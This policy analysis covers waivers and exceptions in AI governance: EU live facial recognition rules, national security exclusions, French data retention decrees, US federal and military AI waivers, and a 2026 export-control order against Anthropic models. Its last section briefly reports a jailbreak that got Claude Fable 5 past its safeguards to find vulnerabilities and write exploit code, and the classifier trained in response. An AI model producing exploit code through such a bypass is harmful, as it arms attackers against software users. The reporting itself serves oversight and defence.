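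Recital 35 calls for an express and specific authorisation for each use. Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric surveillance, argues that approval for whole categories of people doesn't meet this standard. That seems to me to fit the Act's purpose, but the wording is open to dispute because the Act never defines a single "use". If one use can mean a year of continuous scanning, police need the urgency clause only for someone outside the approved categories, which already cover most wanted suspects.

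**Hungary** is a more disputed case. EDRi's *Legal analysis* argues that the biometric surveillance laws it adopted in March 2025 violate the ban.

Few figures are available. The Prague system identified 155 fugitives between 2019 and its shutdown, or roughly two a month, according to passport.news' *Prague Airport Halts Facial Recognition System to Comply with New EU AI*. That is a benefit, but its harms are hard to judge without the number of false matches and passengers scanned. Neither the Czech nor the German authorities appear to have published how often police start without permission or how often judges refuse it.

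### Does the ban restrict police, or legalise the cameras?

The European Parliament adopted a position in favour of a full ban in June 2023, but national governments wanted exceptions for their police. The two sides reached a deal that December after three days of negotiation, and Parliament accepted the exceptions (Biometric Update, *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light for AI*). An investigation by Investigate Europe and EUobserver, summarised by Biometric Update, found that France had led the campaign for police exemptions, supported by countries including Sweden, the Czech Republic and Hungary.

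People who consider the exceptions narrow can point to the requirements police must meet before using live facial recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum emphasises that police must assess the system's effects on rights, and an outside authority must then decide whether the particular use is necessary. The ban also led Prague's police to turn off a system they had used for years, and it stayed off until a new law and a judge allowed it.

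After fans stormed the pitch in May 2026, the president of the football club Slavia Prague threatened to switch on facial recognition cameras that the club had already installed for 16 million crowns. He dropped the plan after a meeting with the data protection authority and named the AI Act as the main obstacle. The Act's police ban probably doesn't apply to a club acting for itself, and data protection law seems the likelier barrier, but the Act may still have discouraged the plan.

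Critics reply that the ban gave governments a template for legalizing live recognition. A Verfassungsblog article concludes that the exceptions could allow a dangerous expansion, partly because the Act never defines a "targeted" person. It also warns that the Act could let police avoid stricter limits in existing data protection law, though a careful national law could prevent that.

Police can use a 24-hour emergency power only if the cameras, the software and the database of faces are in place before the emergency. A government that wants to find an abducted child within an hour therefore has to build a system that can find almost anyone. Once the system exists, each further use takes little extra work, and the pressure to allow more uses grows. In Frankfurt, the state government already plans to use AI to detect weapons as well, according to *Zwischenbilanz Bahnhofsviertel* (Hessische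 Landesregierung, 2026). In Prague, a lawyer for the digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium said the airport rules would very likely spread to other public spaces, according to *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (Expats.cz, 2026).

Each side has a point about a different clause. The urgency clause is fairly well designed because someone outside the police must review each use, but it sets no deadline for a decision, which is a serious flaw that national laws have to fix. The ordinary authorisation is more likely to become a permanent route to using live facial recognition, because its crime condition is nearly always met and the Czech version can last a year and be renewed indefinitely. The Act does not cover uses that governments classify as national security.

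The Prague court called the time limit a key safeguard against permanent and routine use, according to epravo.cz's *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026). The court kept the permit's length secret, citing security and the work of the intelligence services. The legal maximum is 12 months, so the operator will need a new permit around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The court will then have to assess how well the system worked and how it affected people. It will depend heavily on the operator's account because no opposing party takes part.

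## National security: what the EU AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, if an intelligence service ran the cameras at Prague's airport solely to catch foreign spies, the Act would not require it to ask a court first. The exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it covers a private contractor as well as the service that hires it.

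The Act's national security exclusion also covers AI systems not marketed or put into service in the EU, if people in the EU use the output exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not stop a European intelligence service from acting on a face match from an ally's system abroad.

### How the exclusion differs from a derogation

Like any exclusion, this one requires no emergency and no permission, so an intelligence service can use live facial recognition for decades without meeting any of the conditions Article 5 sets for police. The exclusion also removes the Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring.

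Outsiders may have no way to count how often governments use the national security exclusion in Article 2(3), because the Act does not require an agency that relies on it even to record doing so. The only limits on the exclusion are the meanings of "national security" and "exclusively".

National security is hard to define. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou (2024) compares it with public security in EU law. The EU Court of Justice describes threats to national security as activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, such as terrorism. EU law describes threats to public security similarly, as genuine and sufficiently serious threats to society's fundamental interests. The Court's test is that the gravity and specific circumstances of a national security threat must distinguish it from the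 general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply this test when a company puts a system on the market, because a specific threat may later become a general one.

The derogation in Article 46 covers public security and the exclusion covers national security, so the boundary between them is blurred too. A government that can plausibly use either label has a reason to choose national security, because it then needs no finding that the system complies and faces no objections from other governments.

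### When an intelligence service and the police share a system

The legislators knew that systems move between agencies. Recital 24, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, deals with the main combinations:

| What the provider supplied the system for | What somebody uses it for | Does the Act cover that use? | Who must make the system comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security only | National security | No | Nobody |
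| National security only | Police work, even temporarily | Yes | The police force using it |
| Both | Police work | Yes | The provider |
| Both | National security | No | The provider, because it also supplies the police |
| Police work only | National security | No | The provider, for its supply to the police |

The words "in so far" mean that the exclusion applies to each use of a system separately. Despite the word "exclusively", a single police search therefore doesn't make the Act apply to everything the intelligence service does with the system.

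Suppose a country's domestic intelligence service uses live facial recognition at the central station to look for suspected foreign agents. A company built the system for the service alone, so the Act doesn't apply. Whether a judge must approve its use depends on national intelligence law.

In April the police ask to add 15 people wanted for armed robbery. Searching for them is law enforcement, so Article 5 applies in full. The police must also make the system meet the high-risk requirements, and to do that they need technical documents and test results from a supplier whose contract may be secret. The search for the 60 agents can continue as before, using the same cameras.

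The police might then suggest a simpler arrangement, in which they give their list to intelligence officers, who run the search and call them when a robber is spotted. The Act would still apply, because it counts work done on behalf of the police as law enforcement. But the regulator would find the arrangement very hard to detect, because nobody would have registered the search and the intelligence service considers the system outside the regulator's powers.

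The hardest case is a security service's search for a man on its own list who is planning a bombing. Terrorism is both a threat to national security and one of the offences for which police may use live recognition with a judge's approval. If the service looks for him for its own reasons and then tells the police where he is, the search was probably exclusively for national security, even though it led to an ordinary arrest. The Act doesn't specify whether passing on the result changes the purpose. For systems outside the EU, the exemption in Article 2(3) depends on how the output is used, which is an argument for applying the same test inside the EU. Otherwise, the police could regularly use the results of such searches without a judge's approval.

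Vogiatzoglou expects commercial pressure to limit use of the exclusion. Intelligence agencies may lack the money and skill to build AI systems alone, and a company that supplies both intelligence and civilian customers would need at least two versions, one compliant with the Act and one not, which may not be profitable. But Recital 24 also allows the company to sell one compliant version to everybody, which would be cheaper. The intelligence agency would receive a product with the required safeguards, but it could modify the system or ignore the instructions without breaching the Act.

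### The treaty argument and the Court's reply

The legal basis for the exclusion is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 adds that security services have particular operational needs and their own national rules. It describes international law as the better framework for military uses, especially those involving lethal force.

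The Court of Justice has never accepted that a government can set aside EU law just by invoking national security, and it interprets security derogations strictly. In October 2020, it ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* on French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep data about their customers. Under the ruling, a state that intercepts communications with its own equipment may be outside the EU's privacy rules for telecoms, but if it orders a company to store or hand over data, EU law applies and the Court can review the order.

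Article 2(3) makes no such distinction. Governments had proposed almost the same wording in 2021 for a new EU privacy regulation. It became a major obstacle in the negotiations, and the Commission has since withdrawn the proposed regulation. The wording survived in the AI Act, but Vogiatzoglou argues that it may conflict with the Court's case law and that a future judgment could narrow it.

That is possible, but the 2020 judgment doesn't settle it. The Court was interpreting a privacy directive that already regulated telecoms companies, and governments wanted to escape its rules. The AI Act was a new law that left certain activities unregulated from the start. A challenger would probably have to show that the treaties or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights required the Act to cover those activities. The case law is more useful for enforcing other EU laws that may apply to an intelligence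 service's AI system.

### What other law still applies

Data protection law is the most important of these. The EU's general data protection rules and its separate rules for police also exclude national security, but Vogiatzoglou interprets both exclusions using the Court's distinction. On this reading, data protection law and the Charter still apply if an intelligence service's system uses personal data collected by an internet provider or the police. Almost all useful systems for finding people would use some data of this kind.

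*Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the Court's conditions for making telecoms companies run automated analysis on all their customers' traffic and location data. Only national security can justify the analysis, it must be limited in time, and the authorities must publish general information about it. A court or similar body must be able to review the decision, and a person must check each positive result. The models must follow criteria fixed in advance, which rules out self-learning models. In this respect the older case law is stricter than the AI Act, which permits self-learning systems even in high-risk uses.

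The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, so people can take a complaint about surveillance to the European Court of Human Rights. National constitutions and intelligence laws also apply.

These laws protect people's rights, but none of them requires a conformity assessment or the Act's accuracy tests before a system is used. To bring a case, a person must usually know of the surveillance or have good reason to suspect it. Vogiatzoglou considers the Act's own requirements very basic, with many exceptions for police, and doubts that security agencies gain much from being exempt. That is plausible for the accuracy and documentation requirements, but exemption from the ban on live facial recognition matters more.

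### France's one-year orders

France shows what can happen to a security exception that does have a trigger, an end date and court review. Its law required telecoms operators to keep connection data on all their customers, such as whom they contacted, when and from where, but not what they said. Campaign groups and an operator challenged the rules before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. The Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice whether national security, which is the sole responsibility of member states, could justify the requirement.

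On 6 October 2020, the Court ruled that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate data retention, whether to fight crime or to protect national security (Wery, 2020, *Terrorisme et vie privée sont-ils inconciliables ?*). But it allowed an exception while a state faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The government can then order the retention of everyone's data for a limited time, which it can extend if the threat persists, and a court or independent body must be able to review the order.

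The French authorities turned the exception into a yearly procedure:

- **21 April 2021.** The Conseil d'État ruled that the existing threat justified general retention, according to its press release, the Conseil d'État's *Connection data* (2021). The French version, Conseil d'État (2021), adds that the government must reassess the threat regularly and let intelligence services use the data only with an independent authority's approval.
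- **30 July 2021.** A new law let the prime minister order retention by decree for up to a year, and renew the order for as long as the conditions hold.
- **20 October 2021.** Prime Minister Jean Castex signed the first order, *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (Journal officiel, 2021), which took effect immediately.
- **17 October 2022.** His successor, Élisabeth Borne, signed the second, *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (Journal officiel, 2022). It took effect on 21 October, exactly a year after the first appeared in the official journal.

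Both decrees cite a serious and current threat to national security in a single line, and the first also cites urgency. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, complained that the second gave no details or evidence.

The details emerged when two telecoms companies, Free and Free Mobile, and two individuals challenged the second order. In its judgment of 30 June 2023, the Conseil d'État (2023) listed eight terrorist attacks since 2020 and ten foiled plots, three of them in 2022. It also cited instability in the Sahel, the number of people convicted or detained for terrorism, foreign spying during the war in Ukraine, growing activity by far-right and far-left groups, and attempted cyberattacks on financial and industrial systems.

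The judges upheld the order. They found the one-line reason sufficient for a measure of this general kind. They also held that for a renewal, the government has to show only that a serious threat still exists, not that the threat is new or differs in nature or intensity from the year before.

That is a reasonable reading of the Court's permission to extend an order while a threat persists, and the attacks were real. But almost any large European country could draw up a similar list in almost any year, and the Court meant the exception for something more specific than the permanent risk of serious crime. If a list that runs from jihadists to hackers is enough, it is hard to see when the government would have to stop extending the order.

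The dispute was still unresolved in July 2026. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the legal scholar L. M. Landerer, who argues that France is "creatively exploiting" the national security condition and has made general retention the rule. Landerer notes that French prosecutors have continuously affirmed a threat to national security since 1994. Both the Conseil d'État and the Court of Cassation, the highest court for criminal cases, accept France's approach, but experts still disagree about whether it complies with EU law. After the 2021 ruling, EDRi's *France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term* predicted that other countries would follow France.

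The end date is also a weaker limit than it appears, because operators must keep each day's data for a year even if the order expires during that time. If the government had let the first order lapse in October 2022, operators would still have held some of the data until October 2023.

According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, French police also appear able to use the data in ordinary criminal investigations, by having operators preserve particular records from the national security store. The Court of Justice allows access only for the purpose that justified keeping the data or for a more important one, and fighting crime ranks below national security. A 2023 French Senate report acknowledged that French law still didn't fully comply with the Court's rulings.

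The French procedure still had some value, because the government had to publish each order, and companies could contest it and obtain a reasoned judgment on the threat. Nobody can do this with Article 2(3), because there is no order to contest. Member states also want national security left out of a new EU data retention law. The Commission had planned to propose that law by mid-2026, but its prospects now look uncertain.

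### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty doesn't require countries to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence entirely. Its security exemption lacks the AI Act's word "exclusively" and is wider in that respect.

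Unlike Article 2(3), the treaty still requires security activities to comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and to respect democratic institutions. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) refers to existing agreements such as the European Convention on Human Rights, so the condition mostly restates duties governments already had. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and for most private companies to limit the treaty's effect.

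The EU ratified the treaty in 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. The proposed decision on ratification, reproduced by EU Monitor, provides that the EU will implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law, so ratification doesn't bring an intelligence service's cameras under the Act.

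## Waivers in US federal agencies and the US military

Like the EU, the US government leaves national security out of its main rules on AI. A civilian agency that wants to depart from those rules needs a waiver. The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. The current version is Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, which OMB's director signed on 3 April 2025. The memorandum binds agencies but creates no rights for the public, so a person who loses a benefit because of an untested system probably can't rely on it in court.

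### High-impact AI and the required precautions

An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These effects include those on privacy, health, critical infrastructure and access to housing, credit or jobs. Such a system is still high-impact even if an employee approves each decision.

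Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of AI use are high-impact. These include diagnosing patients, screening job applicants, looking for fraud in benefit claims, assessing the risk from visa applicants and identifying people by their faces in public places. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular system doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of the explanation, but OMB sees the explanation itself only if it asks.

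Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. While using the system, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. It must also collect feedback from users and the public, and give people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

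Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. They had to safely stop using any system that didn't comply. The memorandum has no procedure for extending the deadline.

Most of this predates the Trump administration. M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that also had what the Federation of American Scientists describes as clear waiver processes. The 2024 memorandum had separate categories for systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety. M-25-21 merged them, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

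The role of the chief AI officers, who decide on waivers, has changed more than the waiver provisions have. The 2024 memorandum created the post as part of an effort to strengthen AI governance. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) redefines the officers as "change agents and AI advocates", who are supposed to promote AI throughout their agencies as well as manage its risks.

### How a chief AI officer grants a waiver

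The chief AI officer can waive one or more of the requirements for a specific AI application or component only after assessing that system's risks in its particular setting and finding in writing that one of two grounds applies.

The first ground for a waiver is that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall. Suppose a veterans' hospital has a tool that warns of sepsis, and full testing would take four months. If there is already good evidence that the tool saves lives, waiting could be more dangerous than using it before testing is complete.

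The second ground is that the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This ground is much easier to meet than the first. An understaffed benefits office could argue that it can't offer timely human review of every automated decision without falling months behind on payments. Neither ground requires an emergency, and a staff shortage can last for years.

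The officer can't delegate the decision to a subordinate. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must send OMB its scope, its justification and the supporting evidence, but the waiver doesn't need OMB's approval. The officer must track all the agency's waivers centrally, reassess them when circumstances change significantly and certify every year that each is still valid. A waiver has no time limit as long as the officer keeps certifying it.

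As far as law and government policy allow, the agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, or state that it has no waivers. Readers can learn more from these summaries than from the EU's yearly totals on live facial recognition.

The memorandum's weakest part is that it allows all of its precautions to be waived. An officer could in principle waive testing, human oversight and appeals for the same system, though other laws would still apply to it.

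Some agencies have tightened their own waiver terms. The National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. By contrast, the Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, presents a waiver request simply as the alternative to following the precautions.

Pilot programmes need no waiver, but the chief AI officer must certify that the pilot may go ahead. The agency must also apply the precautions where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. A pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", but the memorandum gives no figure for either. The requirement to publish summaries does not mention pilots, which gives an agency that wants to avoid public explanation a reason to call a new system a pilot.

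### The record after the April 2026 deadline

When the deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, most agencies' AI inventories didn't mention waivers, and a few listed them as an option that nobody had used. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in force, and its waiver is the only one FedScoop describes.

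| Agency | What its inventory or statement showed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Energy | One waiver; two deployed systems reclassified as not high-impact |
| Veterans Affairs | Compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact systems; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One system reclassified as not high-impact; another in use without meeting every requirement |
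| NASA | One high-impact system, with its independent review unfinished |
| State | One high-impact system retired; two others with no information on appeals |
| Labor | One high-impact system, which the department described as compliant |
| General Services Administration | No risk levels in its inventory |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory |

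The Department of Energy's waiver lifts the requirement for an independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that draws lessons from document searches. The department classes the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver. The entry quoted by FedScoop doesn't give a reason for the waiver or say how long it lasts.

The single known waiver across 28 agencies may not reflect restraint, because agencies had easier ways to avoid the precautions, such as reclassifying a system, which exempts it altogether. Reclassification isn't necessarily evasion. One of the two systems that the Department of Energy reclassified was Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant that would probably rarely be a principal basis for a decision about anybody's rights. Reclassifying a system that ranks visa applicants would be more worrying.

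Agencies could also miss the deadline without a waiver. M-25-21 required the Environmental Protection Agency to switch off its remaining high-impact system or waive the requirements it hadn't met. The agency did neither, and told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its systems. The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline. A waiver requires a written finding, a report to OMB and a public explanation, so an agency that expects no consequences for being late has little reason to ask for one.

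The most important gap in April was at the Department of Homeland Security, which had posted no updated inventory and didn't respond to FedScoop. Its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database, which is one of the uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said this was no excuse because the deadline had been known for a year.

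Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. More waivers could be an improvement if they replaced undisclosed non-compliance, because each would come with an explanation that outsiders could challenge.

Even this much information is missing for the armed forces and intelligence services. M-25-21 exempts the Department of Defense from listing individual systems and exempts intelligence agencies from both the list and the precautions. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered officials to write an AI policy for national security systems within 90 days. The policy should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate".

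### Autonomous weapons and urgent military need

The Pentagon has had a separate rule since 2012 for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The revised rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or mission can require both approvals again.

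Weapons exempt from this senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack. For example, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship needs no senior review, but a drone that hunts for tanks on its own does. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons at all.

The deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole that the Pentagon kept from the 2012 version. The phrase is loose, and a long war could satisfy it for years. But the decision at least belongs to someone who is responsible for the whole department and doesn't run the weapons programme in question.

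A waiver of the senior review leaves the directive's other duties in place. The armed forces must still test the weapon realistically and design it so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lawyers must check that the weapon complies with domestic and international law, including the law of war, which the people who use it must also follow.

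Nobody outside the government can tell how often the deputy secretary has used this power. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or any that did had received a waiver. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, gives another possible explanation, which is that no part of the department had tried to get approval because it required so much evidence and signatures from such senior people.

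If that is right, the exemptions may matter more than the waiver. A team avoids the senior review if it keeps an operator choosing the targets, much as Energy avoided the civilian precautions by reclassifying its software. For weapons this can be a good result because it leaves a person in charge, but it is less reassuring if the operator has two seconds to approve each target and nearly always agrees.

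Congress has since made it harder to use the waiver secretly. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, gives the secretary of defense 30 days to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver under the directive or its successors. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified, although details can go into a classified annex. The committees don't have to publish the notice, so the public may still not learn of a waiver. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

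The directive may be about to change. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* noted that time was running out. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

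AI changes fast, so yearly revision makes sense. But it also gives officials a chance each year to remove a requirement they find inconvenient, rather than waive it and have to report the waiver to Congress.

### The Barrier Removal Board

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy under Hegseth's name. It calls for an "AI-first" force and for soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. To speed this up, it directs the under secretary for research and engineering to establish a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and has authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" and escalate obstacles for immediate resolution.

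The strategy bars the board only from waiving requirements in statutes, the laws that Congress passes. It sets no conditions for granting a waiver, requires no findings, gives waivers no end date, and doesn't require the board to report them to anyone. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the power as covering any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, but the strategy doesn't limit waivers to requirements that slow delivery.

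Much of military oversight consists of non-statutory requirements. The passage that creates the board lists the "blockers" Hegseth wants to eliminate, including rules on data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. It also lists authorisations to operate, the security approvals software needs before it can run on military networks. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks. No list of the board's decisions appears to be public.

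The autonomous weapons directive is also non-statutory. The strategy doesn't mention it, and the board may never waive any of it. But the strategy's wording would let the board waive realistic testing, which a waiver by the deputy secretary would leave in place. The Pentagon might not have to tell Congress, because the notification law covers waivers "under" the directive, and the Pentagon could argue that the board acts under the January strategy instead. Congress could close this gap by requiring notice whenever anyone lifts one of the directive's requirements.

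The administration wrote a tighter waiver into NSPM-11 than into its January strategy. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no supplier should be able to disable or restrict an AI system that the forces depend on. An agency head who needs such a company can make an exception for a fixed period of up to one year, but must personally report it in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. The January strategy does not require the board to give a reason, set an end date or report to the White House when it waives a test.

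The strategy requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which prevents suppliers from imposing their own limits on uses that the law allows. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic refused contract changes in early 2026 that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions. If contracts can't contain such limits and the board can waive the department's own, the only remaining limits are the law and commanders' judgement.

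### Speed against oversight

The argument for the board is that AI changes quickly. If testing and security approval take a year, soldiers will always have models a year out of date, and an adversary with fewer rules may have better ones. The strategy concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the board, told GovCIO Media that speed defines victory in the AI era.

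This argument has some merit, because large organisations accumulate rules that made sense for aircraft and ships, and often only those at the top can set them aside. For example, two parts of the department may each insist on a full security check of the same software, and the strategy calls for them to accept each other's approvals. A board that meets every month can settle such disputes in weeks. Since the department wrote these rules, there is little objection in principle to letting it decide when they do more harm than good.

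NSPM-11 also accuses rivals of using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Developers use similar reasoning in their competitor clauses. But the White House doesn't conclude that the United States should drop its own standards. The memorandum requires rigorous testing and keeps commanders accountable, so it offers less support for a board with unlimited discretion than its introduction might suggest.

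Critics object that the arrangement is permanent. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that the board turns governance from a baseline into a negotiable exception. Once the department has labelled testing a blocker and set up a monthly meeting to remove blockers, testers have to justify keeping a test, whereas normally the person who wants to skip it has to explain why.

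The strategy's wording and incentives support this reading. It tells officials to approach risk "as if we were at war" and expects the AI race to last "for the foreseeable future", so officials can cite the race to justify a waiver at every meeting. It also measures its main projects by how fast they deploy AI and ties funding to the results, but sets no comparable target for finding faults before deployment.

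The commentary also raises concerns about retirements, buyouts and job cuts, which have shrunk the workforce that buys and checks military technology. Granting a waiver well takes expertise, because someone has to know what the waived test would have caught and whether another precaution can catch it instead. With fewer experts, the board will depend more on what the programme's own managers tell it.

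Much of the disagreement depends on what the board actually waives, which outsiders can't see. The critics have little to worry about if it mostly removes duplicate paperwork. But if it regularly lets untested software near weapons, speed doesn't justify the waivers, because a system that fails in combat wastes more time than the test would have taken. A log of each waiver's requirement, system, reason and end date would help settle the question, and the board could keep sensitive entries classified. The log would also serve the board's own purpose by helping to identify rules the department should probably repeal, such as one waived ten times without trouble.

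## An emergency order against released models: the United States and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive rules that slow AI down. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used an emergency order to restrict AI, forcing two models offline within hours. No AI law gave it this power, so it relied on export controls, which govern the transfer of sensitive goods and know-how to foreigners.

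Anthropic built Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on the same underlying system. Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled experts at finding and exploiting security holes in software, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking.

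### From release to withdrawal

- **2 June.** President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could then give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
- **9 June.** Anthropic released both models. The government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release, a person close to the company said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
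- **12 June.** At 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, and its own staff were no exception. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.
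- **26 June.** A second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed off.
- **30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. With their prompts, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

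Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong.

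In his withdrawal letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to looking for and dealing with security risks, working with the government on protocols for current and future models, and reporting malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

### How export-control law reaches a single company

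The department normally adds a technology to its control list by publishing a rule. But its regulations also let it tell a particular company privately, without public rulemaking, that a specific export needs a licence. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. The letter in this case included a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. The letters often come before a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic was much wider because it covered every foreign national. It also covered foreign employees in the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil counts as an export, known as a "deemed export".

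Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

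Mayer Brown's lawyers question this use of the law. A 2025 rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The June letter covered the model itself, and a customer who types questions into Fable 5 never receives the weights. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department also advised companies that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have that authority.

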